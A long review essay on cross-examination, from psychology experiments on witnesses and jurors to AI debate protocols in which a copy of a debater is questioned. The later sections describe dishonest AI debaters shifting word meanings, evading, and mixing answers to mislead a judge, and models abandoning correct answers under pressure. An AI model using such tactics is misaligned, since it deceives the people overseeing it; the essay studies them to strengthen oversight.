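The children in these experiments were mostly trying to tell the truth, whereas Wigmore's claim was about exposing falsehood. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (Fogliati and Bussey, 2015) therefore included children who were coached to lie. Its 149 participants, aged about six or nine, took part in a staged event. The experimenters coached one group to report a misdeed they had not seen and another to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and was not coached.

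Most of the coached children lied in their first interview. In the second, cross-examination led them to tell the truth more often than repeating the original questions did, as Wigmore would have expected. But it also led uncoached children to take back true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral events. In a real trial, where nobody knows which children have been coached, a lawyer could present either kind of retraction as proof that the original allegation was a lie.

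### Negative and leading questions

Cross-examiners use several kinds of question that ordinary interviewers avoid, and some may do more damage than others. In 2022, psychologists at the University of Warwick tested five kinds. In their first experiment, 151 people watched a sequence of pictures about a woman stealing from a university department, answered 20 simple questions, and then answered a mixture of question types three to five days later. The examples below adapt the study's wording to the warehouse.

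| Type | Example | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Is it right that the door was locked? | 7.6 seconds |
| Leading | It is right that the door was locked, isn't it? | 8.1 seconds |
| Negative | Is it not right that the door was locked? | 10.2 seconds |
| Double negative | Is it not right that the door was not locked? | 13.6 seconds |
| Leading with feedback | Most people said that the door was locked. They're right about that, aren't they? | Not calculated |

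People were less accurate on negative and double-negative questions than on simple ones. A second experiment with 352 people confirmed this for negative questions but found no significant effect for double negatives. Leading questions did not measurably reduce accuracy in the first experiment. In the second, they always suggested something false, and people answered them more accurately than simple questions. People who had rejected a false suggestion changed their answers only 5% of the time when the experimenters told them that most others accepted it.

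Some errors on negative questions were probably errors of language. If the door was locked, the researchers counted "no" as the right answer to "Is it not right that the door was locked?" Plenty of people would say "yes" and mean the same thing. Participants who added an explanation in their own words were much more accurate on these questions, which suggests that they remembered the event correctly but often picked the wrong word. Jurors would hear only the wrong word unless the witness had a chance to explain, and cross-examiners rarely allow that. Child witnesses may not notice when they have misunderstood a question. In a study that Zajac and colleagues describe, when children thought they had understood a question phrased in "lawyerese", they had understood it only 54% of the time.

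The finding on leading questions is more surprising, and other experiments contradict it. Researchers who questioned people about a film of a hit-and-run found that forceful leading questions reduced accuracy the most, and that neither a booklet about cross-examination nor trying to build rapport protected the witnesses. The Warwick participants answered on a website, with no lawyer in front of them, and had recently answered questions about the same details, which may have strengthened their memories. Leading questions may be much easier to resist on a screen than from a barrister who keeps repeating them.

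### What a changed answer reveals

The Warwick results show that a changed answer can be weak evidence that a witness is unreliable, although lawyers often rely on it. In the first experiment, people changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, but most of the first answers had been right. The counts for unchanged answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What happened to the first answer | It had been right | It had been wrong | Share that had been right |
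|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 724 | 369 | 66% |
| Unchanged | about 1,550 | about 330 | about 83% |

When a witness changed her answer, the chance that her first answer was right fell from about 77% to 66%. A judge who saw the change would have had some reason to trust the first answer less, but would still have done better to believe it than the new one. If only half of the first answers had been right, the same rates of change would have made the new answer more likely to be right. A judge therefore needs to know how reliable such witnesses usually are, as well as how readily they change their answers.

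A change of answer may reveal even less when the witness might be lying. In *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross‐Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016), children aged six to eleven played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents coached their children to claim that two activities had taken place when they hadn't. For the other children, both activities had taken place. The 56 children who reported both activities then faced neutral questions and cross-examination. Both groups mostly kept to their stories under neutral questions. Under cross-examination, the lying children became more accurate and the truthful ones became less accurate by a corresponding amount. Neither kind of questioning distinguished the lying children from the truthful ones.

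The main weakness of cross-examination as a test of truth is that pressure and confusing wording can make both honest and dishonest witnesses retract their testimony. A retraction is therefore good evidence of a lie only if the questions are harder for a liar to withstand than for a truthful witness.

### Jurors and mistaken eyewitnesses

Cross-examination might still help jurors by showing them the witness's manner, her hesitations or the contradictions in her story. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Juror Perceptions in Eyewitness Identification* (1979), Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged the theft of a calculator in front of 127 students, who then tried to pick out the thief from six photographs. They cross-examined 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had chosen the wrong person, while 201 other students acted as jurors.

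*Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* (Greathouse, 2009) reports how often jurors believed witnesses who were questioned in one of two ways. Some witnesses faced leading questions, which sometimes asserted something false and tried to draw out contradictions. Others faced mostly open-ended questions that did neither.

| Questioning | Jurors believed accurate witnesses | Jurors believed mistaken witnesses | Difference |
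|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 84% | 73% | 11 points |
| Non-leading | 76% | 86% | −10 points |

Jurors believed accurate witnesses slightly more often than mistaken ones after leading questions, but less often after non-leading questions. Wells and his co-workers also reported these results as d′, a statistic that is zero when a judge can't tell the two groups apart. It was 0.35 for leading questions, about what an unbiased judge would score by being right 57% of the time. It was −0.39 for non-leading questions and 0.02 overall. Only 18 witnesses were mistaken, so a few persuasive ones could have produced the odd result for non-leading questions.

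The jurors relied mostly on how confident a witness seemed, which accounted for half of the variation in whether they believed her and was unrelated to whether she was right. The results support one style of questioning over another, but they don't show that either is better than none, because every juror saw a cross-examination. In 1989, Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor had real lawyers, both experienced and inexperienced, question accurate and mistaken witnesses. The jurors rated the defendant's guilt about the same for both kinds of witness, whatever the lawyer's experience.

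A witness's confidence becomes an even worse guide to her accuracy when someone tells her that she picked the right person. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined the results of more than 20 articles on such confirming feedback. Among mistaken witnesses, 29% of those who had received the feedback were very confident, compared with 6% of those who had not. In principle, a cross-examiner can counter this effect by revealing the feedback in court.

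Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested whether cross-examination can counter the effect of feedback on a witness's testimony. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport, then a line-up that did or didn't include him. Half of the students made a correct identification and half a mistaken one. The experimenter told some of them "Good job! You got the guy" and said nothing to the others. All the students testified on video and were then cross-examined about whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether the comment might have affected their testimony. Another 128 people watched four witnesses each, and half of these viewers saw the cross-examinations.

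| Witness received feedback | Viewer saw cross-examination | Believed accurate witnesses | Believed mistaken witnesses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% | 36% | 30 points |
| No | Yes | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Yes | No | 64% | 53% | 11 points |
| Yes | Yes | 72% | 61% | 11 points |

Feedback made it much harder for viewers to tell the witnesses apart, and cross-examination did not reverse this. Cross-examination may have helped with witnesses who had received no feedback, but the apparent gain could easily be due to chance. The cross-examiner also had little to ask those witnesses beyond whether anyone had commented and how confident they were.

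The lawyer's questions produced the admissions a defence lawyer would want. Every witness who had received feedback acknowledged it, and when the questioner described the research on feedback and asked if the same thing might have happened to them, 92% agreed that it might. But viewers believed them as readily as before. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people may not realise how damaging feedback is. The admissions also came from almost everyone, so they could hardly help a viewer work out which witnesses were mistaken. Witnesses who denied that feedback had made them more certain were about as certain as those who admitted it, so even a denial was uninformative about confidence.

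Jurors may also read too much into a witness having faced hostile questions. Coburn had 532 students rate recorded interviews, matched for accuracy, with children from the magic-show experiment. The students thought the cross-examined children were less susceptible to suggestive questions than children who had answered the original questions twice. Perhaps they assumed that a child who had come through cross-examination must be hard to sway.

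### Questions that are harder for liars

Lebensfeld and Smalarz point out that Wigmore was describing how cross-examination exposes liars, and that an honestly mistaken witness has no deceit to uncover. To test cross-examination on liars, Greathouse sent 106 students on a scavenger hunt, each with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters and either pocketed a wallet or left it behind. She told some students to testify truthfully about the wallet and others to lie, either to protect a guilty partner or to accuse an innocent one. The students then faced a traditional cross-examination, one based on lie-detection research, or none. Mock jurors watched the testimony as part of a theft trial. The type of cross-examination made no difference to how truthful they thought the witnesses were.

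The research-based version borrowed a technique from police interviewing, in which the questioner gets a full account before revealing the evidence. Suppose the warehouse owner denies being near the building on the night of the fire, and the lawyer has a receipt from a petrol station across the street. If the lawyer begins with the receipt, the owner can say he stopped for petrol on his way home. If the lawyer first asks for a full account of the evening, a guilty owner may already have claimed that he never left the house by the time he sees the receipt. An innocent owner who had stopped for petrol would probably have mentioned it. This order of questioning therefore makes cross-examination harder for a liar than for an honest witness, which pressure and double negatives cannot do.

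Maria Hartwig and colleagues found in 2005 that holding back evidence can help expose liars. They sent people to a shop to fetch a videotape from under a briefcase, and told half of them to steal a wallet from the briefcase. Everyone then claimed to be innocent. When the interviewer held back the fingerprint and eyewitness evidence until the end, the thieves contradicted it more often, and observers were better at spotting their lies. In Greathouse's trial, holding back the damaging evidence changed how the liars behaved, but jurors judged them just as truthful as before. A contradiction may therefore help only if the judge recognises its significance.

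Jurors respond to inconsistency when a lawyer points it out. In an experiment by Berman, Narby and Cutler, they were less likely to convict when an eyewitness had contradicted himself about a central detail, but not when the detail was peripheral. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because liars often repeat their story almost word for word, while honest witnesses tend to add details when they retell theirs.

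### Cross-examination or an opposing expert

Jurors may have more trouble judging expert witnesses than other witnesses, because they can't easily assess the science. Kirshenbaum (2021), in *Persuasion Factors that Influence the Effectiveness of Cross-Examination of a Forensic Expert*, notes that forensic experts often testify with more certainty than their methods justify. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the influence of Daubert's cross-examination safeguard on attorneys' and jurors' judgments*, discusses how the Supreme Court addressed unreliable science in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping it out. For weak evidence that judges admit, the Court recommended vigorous cross-examination and evidence from the other side, such as a second expert.

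Cross-examination can damage an expert's credibility without showing any flaw in the science. In 1990, Saul Kassin and colleagues had people read a rape trial in which the lawyer asked a psychologist testifying as an expert whether peers thought poorly of the psychologist's work. The question lowered the expert's credibility even when the expert denied it, or when the other lawyer objected and the questioner withdrew it. A similar attack on the complainant had no such effect. A lawyer could ask a good expert this question as easily as a bad one, so it biases people against experts without helping them tell which experts are good.

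More specific questions can do better. Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera reported in 2015 that a scientifically informed cross-examination could teach mock jurors to notice when a study lacked a control group. But the lawyer has to understand the flaw to ask about it, and the expert has an incentive to play it down.

An opposing expert can explain the flaw directly, but may also make jurors distrust experts in general. Lora Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that mock jurors who heard an opposing expert became more sceptical of the first expert's testimony, regardless of whether the research behind it was sound. Earlier experiments on experts who explain the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence were more encouraging. A single expert appointed by the court made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses without helping them tell strong evidence from weak. An expert hired by the defence helped them somewhat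 to tell the difference, without making them more sceptical overall. Opposing experts, one for each side, most increased both jurors' scepticism and their ability to tell strong evidence from weak.

Whether jurors notice a flaw in a police line-up, and whether expert testimony helps them do so, depends on the flaw. In *How Effective Are the Cross-Examination and Expert Testimony Safeguards?*, Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002) showed 800 mock jurors a trial that turned on a line-up, and varied whether it was biased by its choice of faces, its instructions or the way police presented it. Jurors noticed a biased choice of faces fairly well by themselves but largely missed the other two problems. Expert testimony helped them only with the biased instructions.

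These experiments used different cases and mostly tested one safeguard at a time, so they don't show that an opposing expert is generally better than cross-examination. An opposing expert seems most useful when jurors need to learn something that the first expert won't tell them. In the arson trial, the defence could spend an hour asking the fire investigator whether burn patterns prove that someone used petrol. A second investigator could explain in a few minutes that an ordinary fire can leave the same patterns.

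### Question periods in competitive debate

Student debaters cross-examine each other instead of witnesses. The University of Oregon introduced the practice in the 1920s, and it has since spread to most American debate formats. Policy debate has four three-minute question periods, and Lincoln-Douglas debate has two, one for each side. In Public Forum, debaters on both sides question each other in periods called crossfire, and all four debaters take part in the last one.

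The person answering is an advocate who knows only what is in the evidence, so questions about memory or eyesight would be pointless. Debaters mainly use the time to find out what the other side means and to commit it to a position. The side blaming the wiring might ask whether its opponents' expert ruled out an electrical fault or simply found no sign of one. If the answer is "ruled out", the next speaker can read out the sentence in the expert's report that contradicts this. By a common convention, judges give an admission little weight until someone uses it in a speech, which gives the other side a chance to explain it.

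The pressure that distorts a witness's testimony should affect debaters less, because they don't have to rely on a fading memory and have practised under hostile questions. The more likely problem is that debaters never concede, since each has to defend an assigned side whether or not it is right. A judge can therefore learn little from a refusal to concede, and should pay more attention to whether the answers agree with each other and with the documents. Debaters can also easily evade questions in three minutes, since a long answer uses up the questioner's time.

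No published experiment seems to have run the same debates with and without question periods and compared the judges' decisions. Tournament results can't provide this comparison, because every debate in a given format has the same question periods. Coaches and judges widely believe that good questioning wins rounds. It may do so by exposing weak arguments, or simply by impressing the judge, whichever side is right. To separate these explanations, experimenters would need to use motions with known answers and check whether question periods help the correct side more than the incorrect one.

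## Cross-examination between AI debaters

A student or AI debater who faces a hostile question can give whatever answer suits their side at that moment. Researchers can make the questioning of an AI debater stricter by saving a copy of it when it makes a claim and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point.

### A word with two meanings

The OpenAI team that tested recursive debate with people in 2019 devised this cross-examination rule to deal with ambiguity. Suppose the owner of a warehouse set fire to it, but the dishonest debater argues that the wiring was faulty and that faulty wiring could have started the fire. The fuse box lacked a label, so the wiring broke the building code. If the honest debater denies that the wiring was faulty, the dishonest one points to the missing label. If the honest debater denies that a missing label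 could start a fire, the dishonest one replies that "faulty" means liable to overheat. Each claim is true under one meaning of "faulty", but no single meaning makes both true.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Recursion made the trick easier because each round covers only one part of an argument. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain that the opponent's current meaning would invalidate a claim from an earlier round, and this didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because honest debaters are inevitably ambiguous at times too.

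The dishonest debater used the same trick in the team's dispute over prime numbers, counting five primes up to 10 by adding three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The sum counts 5 twice if "between" includes 5, and otherwise the second count should be one, because 7 is the only prime left.

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in that range | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | 5 and 7 | The groups can't be added, because both contain 5 |
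| Excludes 5 | 7 | The range contains one prime, not two |

If the dishonest debater can wait to see which part its opponent attacks, it can pick the meaning that protects that part.

The same thing happened with less obvious wording in a debate about a floating iceberg that contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total water displaced may not. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't change. Barnes and colleagues expected this problem to be worse with concepts the judge knows less well than volume.

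### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the team's rules, a debater may present a cross-examination in place of an argument. The debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, taken just after it wrote that text, answers within the same limit. The questioner can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

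In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols before deciding what to attack. The copy can't tell which meaning is safe. In the team's example, the copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater then attacks the claim that this range contains two primes, and can quote the definition if the dishonest debater tries to change it. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

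The dishonest debater could try to avoid committing to one meaning by having its copies give different answers. But if half the copies give one meaning and half give the other, asking ten copies will produce both meanings 99.8% of the time, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Even if only one copy in five gives the rarer meaning, asking ten will produce both about 89% of the time.

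Evasion is harder to deal with. A copy might say that neither meaning is quite right, or that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasive answer. Barnes and colleagues argued that evasion also hurts the debater that uses it, because a debater that refuses to say whether a claim is true can hardly rely on that claim later. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

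### Why separate copies make debate more powerful

A single clarifying question would resolve an ambiguous word such as "between". Ambiguity is more serious when an idea is too big to state precisely in the space the judge can read. For example, to settle a PSPACE problem by repeatedly halving a program's run, a debater has to write out the program's entire memory at the midpoint. If the memory is larger than the transcript, the debater can only describe it vaguely, and an enormous number of different memory states may fit the description.

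Cross-examination helps because a copy of a debater can answer questions about one small part of something too large to write down. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2^100 countries, and a debater claims that it can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Nobody could write out the whole colouring, but the opponent can ask the debater's copy for the colour of any one country.

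A debater that heard every question could cheat by naming different colours for any two neighbouring countries it was asked about, even if no valid colouring of the whole map existed. If a fresh copy of the debater answers each question, no copy knows what the others have said, so consistent answers amount to a colouring fixed in advance. If the debater's claim that a valid colouring exists is false, that colouring must give some pair of neighbours the same colour. The honest opponent finds such a pair, asks one copy about each country and shows the judge the two answers. If the copies vary their answers, the opponent can ask about the same country several times and show the judge the inconsistency.

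This map problem belongs to a class called NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if a program can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most exponentially with the problem's size. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and probably much more. Barnes and Christiano proved that debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP if the debaters play perfectly.

The extra power comes from an older idea in complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power questions a powerful adviser she doesn't trust. With one adviser, she can settle the problems in PSPACE. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced a version with several advisers who can't communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two such advisers are enough for the judge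 to settle exactly the problems in NEXP.

The judge can use the second adviser to check that the first isn't adjusting its answers to fit its earlier ones. She puts all her questions to the first adviser, then picks one at random and puts it to the second, who has heard nothing else. If she asks 100 questions and the first adviser adjusts at least one answer, she has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the mismatch. After 1,000 repetitions, the chance that the advisers escape detection every time is at most about 1 in 23,000. The advisers therefore do best to answer from a script fixed in advance, whereas a lone adviser could adjust its answers without this risk. Babai and colleagues write that this "seemingly slight difference accounts for the apparently huge increase in power".

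In a debate, the opponent can find errors that the judge would otherwise have to find. If a map of 2^100 countries has just one pair of neighbours with the same colour, the colouring would pass almost any random check, so Babai and colleagues used algebra to encode solutions so that random questions expose an error. An honest debater can point to the bad pair instead. Babai and colleagues also cite earlier work by Peterson and Reif that describes NEXP as a game between one player and two opponents who can't communicate with each other, which is very close to a debater questioning two copies of its rival.

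### What the theory assumes

The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest debater can predict what its opponent's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that the debaters are copies of one model, so each should know what the other knows. That shared knowledge isn't guaranteed in practice, because two copies arguing opposite sides may spend their effort on different parts of the problem.

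For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano found a limit of the complexity class MA, which applies even with cross-examination. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a copy of a debater can be made to say what it meant but can't locate an error it doesn't know about.

Copies of the debaters remain useful even when the debaters have limited computing power. In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let both debaters and the judge question independent copies. They note that this doesn't require running several models at once, because deleting the earlier messages from a language model's input has the same effect.

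They also use copies to draw random numbers. In their example about studies of caffeine and learning, a debater may say that people would call a study flawed with 75% probability. The protocol then has to pick an outcome at random with that probability, but the debater would rather pick the convenient one. Each side therefore asks a fresh copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't control the result.

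In their 2026 work on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" more loosely, to mean pointing the judge to one disputed step of a calculation.

### Substitutes for copying a person

The OpenAI team couldn't copy the people in its debates, so it devised two substitutes.

One option was to backtrack in good faith. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the round where the opponent made the original statement. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and the questioner may choose different moves from there. If a debate ends without backtracking, each side must have been able to predict every answer it wanted to use, which is as good as having the other side commit to those answers in advance. But a losing debater could backtrack forever, and even honest debaters might need an impractical number of replays if they often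 surprised each other.

The other substitute used teams of two. One member of each team debates while the partners wait outside. The debaters write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Ann thinks Bob has changed the meaning of a word to suit the current state of the debate, she issues a challenge. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question as Bob. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method when they published it.

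Commenters on the write-up soon found ways to abuse the challenge rule. Ann's partner has an even chance of guessing correctly even if Bob has done nothing wrong, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge. A challenge also lets Ann's partner read the whole debate, including any new meaning that Ann now needs to defend. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from challenging.

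One commenter suggested that Ann ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner disagree. This removes the guessing, but Ann could ask something obscure and irrelevant, like whether a tree that falls with nobody nearby makes a sound, and hope that two honest partners answer differently. Bob and his partner could also agree to say "yes" to everything, though randomly flipping the question's wording might prevent that.

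By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had simplified the method so that the partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the cross-examination directly. This gives debaters a good reason to write clear notes, and nobody has to guess who wrote what. The method still depends on the partner understanding the notes, whereas a copy of an AI debater would start with everything the original had in its input.

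### An unstable game

Copying an AI debater avoids most of these difficulties but creates a problem for training. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent can't predict which meaning its copies will choose, but the copies must all choose the same one. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and a team loses if its members play different moves. If a team always plays rock, the other team will learn to play paper. If its members choose at random, they will match only a third of the time. Neither approach is stable, and the researchers suspected that cross-examination had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides used, at least one side could do better by switching.

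In training, the debaters might therefore keep changing tactics instead of settling down. An honest debater has no reason to be unpredictable about what it meant, so the instability might affect mainly dishonest strategies, and honesty could still win on average. But training might not go that way, and Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might give dishonest debaters new ways to create confusion and force a draw.

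### Copies compared with witnesses

An AI copy has several advantages over a witness in court. It doesn't tire, and it doesn't forget anything between making a statement and answering questions about it, whereas witnesses in psychologists' experiments often waited weeks or months between the two. If each question goes to a fresh copy, pressure can't build up over a long interrogation. A debater can also ask ten fresh copies the same question to find out how often the answer changes, which a lawyer can't do with a human witness who remembers being asked before.

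The questions may also separate honest speakers from dishonest ones better than a lawyer's questions do. When asked what a word means, a dishonest debater, who needs it to have two meanings, should find it harder to answer than an honest one, who usually needs only one.

Language models, like witnesses, can change correct answers under pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) tests this with 2,052 multiple-choice questions and seven models. When a model answers correctly, the experimenters show it an argument for a wrong option and see whether it switches. The arguments come in four lengths and are written by either the same model or a different one. The study treats switching as a sign that the original answer was unstable. In a debate, a dishonest questioner could try to exploit this by including a misleading argument in a question. Even a fresh copy of the debater, which has faced no earlier pressure,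 can change its answer in response to a single loaded question.

The right to choose which answer to show makes this danger worse. Suppose an honest debater's copies give a careless answer 2% of the time. A dishonest opponent who asks ten times has about an 18% chance of getting at least one. Since the judge rules against any debater she catches lying, an apparent contradiction could make the honest debater lose. Showing the judge all ten answers, or at least how many copies gave each one, would make it much easier to tell an occasional slip from a deliberate double meaning. Restricting questions to what a statement meant, and forbidding new arguments in the questions, would also help.

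### Experiments on questioning language models

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment without opposing debaters. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model questioned another about a factual claim it had made, then decided whether the claim was correct. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and the same model could play both roles with different instructions. In one example, a model had said that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage was, it answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

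Across several models and question sets, examiners caught over 70% of the false claims, and over 80% of the claims they rejected were false. On one set of trivia questions, ChatGPT caught 81% of its own false claims when it examined each one several times and took the majority verdict, compared with only 18% when it was simply asked whether it was sure. ChatGPT's original answers were right about 77% of the time, so the published figures imply that the examiners wrongly rejected only about 4% of its correct claims. The examiners therefore distinguished true claims from false ones well, at least for factual questions and 2023 models.

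This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that cross-examination would work as well in a debate. The models were mostly making honest mistakes, and a model may contradict its own mistake more readily than a deliberate lie. The examiner had no side to defend, so it had no reason to ask misleading questions. The model under examination could also see the earlier conversation, which would let a dishonest debater adapt its answers.

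Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, come closer to the theory by studying how a weaker AI system can learn to question stronger ones that it doesn't trust. One of their protocols has two provers and can settle problems in NEXP. When checking code, for example, the weaker system could send one prover's answer to the other through a separate channel. They tested their approach on a puzzle about networks and on code written to a specification. However, the weaker system asks the questions in this protocol, so it tests interactive proofs rather than cross-examination between debaters.

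No published experiment seems to have measured whether cross-examining copies of a debater makes the judge of an AI debate more accurate. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no accuracy figures. Recent debates with human judges have used simpler formats. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the debaters and the judge take fixed turns for three rounds. Carro and colleagues also used three rounds of arguments in 2026. Their debaters were told to stay consistent and never concede, but did not question each other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists cross-examination among the debate protocols it wants complexity theorists to study.

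A direct test would be fairly easy to run with current models. Experimenters could hold the same debates with and without cross-examination, on questions that depend on ambiguous terms. In cross-examination, a copy of the debater would answer with the later messages deleted from its view. Experimenters would also need debates in which the opponent being questioned can see the whole debate. If judges did equally well in those, the benefit would come from asking questions rather than from copying the debaters. Both debaters should be able to ask questions, because a rule that exposes dishonest debaters could still reduce accuracy if it tripped up honest ones just as often.

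## What the judge may do, and how several judges decide

Some procedures let the judge ask questions instead of leaving them all to the two sides. American jurors usually don't question witnesses, but in some courts they can submit written questions, which the presiding judge asks the witness if the rules of evidence allow it.

### Questions and notes in the jury box

The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested this practice in real trials. In 1988 they reported an experiment with 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. They decided at random whether jurors could ask questions and whether they could take notes, and jurors, judges and lawyers filled in questionnaires afterwards. *Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) describes a larger, similar experiment with 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in state and federal courts.

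According to The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, jurors asked an average of between 2.3 and 5.1 questions per trial, or less than one an hour. Those who could ask questions felt better informed and thought the questioning of witnesses had been thorough. In Wisconsin, taking notes made jurors more satisfied with the trial and did not distract them. In *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996), Heuer and Penrod reviewed both experiments and found no harm from either practice.

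Neither experiment can show whether questions or notes led to more correct verdicts, because nobody knew the right verdict in these trials, and jurors who feel better informed may still be wrong. The case for notes is slightly stronger, since mock jurors who take them recall more of the evidence and answer questions about it more accurately. But notes should matter less in a written debate, where the judge can reread everything.

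### Questions from the judge of an AI debate

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge question AI debaters made a significant difference.

One likely reason is that the opponent already asks most of what the judge would ask. If one side in the warehouse dispute relies on the owner's new insurance policy, the other side will ask why he bought it before the judge does. A judge's questions should add more when neither debater wants to raise a subject, or when one side has private facts. AI debaters have rarely had private facts in experiments, so the results may underestimate how much a judge's questions could help.

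Questions may also do harm. A judge who explains her doubts helps the honest debater address them, but she also shows the dishonest one what to work on. If she announces a provisional verdict, she may strengthen the advantage of speaking last.

Rules could instead tell the judge what to look for. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation from four stories, so physical evidence may simply have been a good guide in those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, much as some legal scholars recommend checklists for courts. Asking judges to watch for manipulative rhetoric seems less promising, because only 30% of participants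 could say which side had used it, though those who could were less likely to favor that side (48%, against 63% for everyone else).

### What 507 people learned from debates

Carro and colleagues measured how judges changed their minds. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable. In each of three rounds, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued simultaneously, one for each statement.

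The 507 participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft existed at all. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. In a variation, participants made the final choice from a new pair of statements on the same topic, to test whether they had learned something more general.

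| What participants saw | People | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 and 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 and 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 and 73 |

The gain after a debate was statistically significant, but the gain on the related question was not. Consultancy barely changed accuracy but raised confidence the most.

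The published percentages also show who switched. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (35%), and 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it (11%). In the consultancy group, 16 of 39 corrected a wrong answer (41%) and 18 of 41 abandoned a right one (44%). Consultants were at least as good at changing people's minds, but people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, as expected when half the consultants are arguing for the wrong answer.

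The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it looks, however. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the difference between the final accuracies (57.6% and 48.8%) could easily be due to chance in groups this small. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong at the end. Rahman and colleagues had also found that debate helped such people but didn't fully correct them.

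Human judges who were more confident in their verdicts were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled several groups of judges who had read debates and found that 61% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but fewer than three in ten judges were that confident. A developer who kept only these verdicts would have a more accurate training signal but far fewer verdicts to train on.

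### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models, all weaker than the debaters by standard benchmarks.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
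| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so those models had little to learn from a debate. The people in the experiment had more to learn, as did the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, who had no access to the story.

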